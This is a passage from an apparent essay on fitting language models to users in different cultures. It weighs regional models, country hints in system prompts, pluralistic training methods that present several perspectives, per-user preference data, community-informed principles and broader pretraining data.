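The case for a regional model is strongest when the target is matching national survey answers, provided the model is in fact closer to local opinion. But that closeness could make the model worse for a user who disagrees with the majority. Adding the user's country to the system prompt has the same drawback, so it is better used to supply local facts than to decide what to advise.

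The second target depends on varied examples. Sorensen and colleagues suggest collecting several different answers to a request and training the model to combine them. An earlier system, Modular Pluralism, used a main model, separate models for different communities and another model to summarize the results. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains one small model to present several perspectives alone, which should be easier to use in an ordinary chatbot.

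To follow each user's values, a model needs preference data from people who want different things and a way to tell which answer suits whom. Using written principles requires less data about individual users, but people from the affected societies should have a say in them. Otherwise, the developer's own culture may become the rule for everyone.

Broader pretraining data would help with all four, since each works better if the model knows something about life in the user's society. This makes it the easiest remedy to defend without first settling the argument about values.
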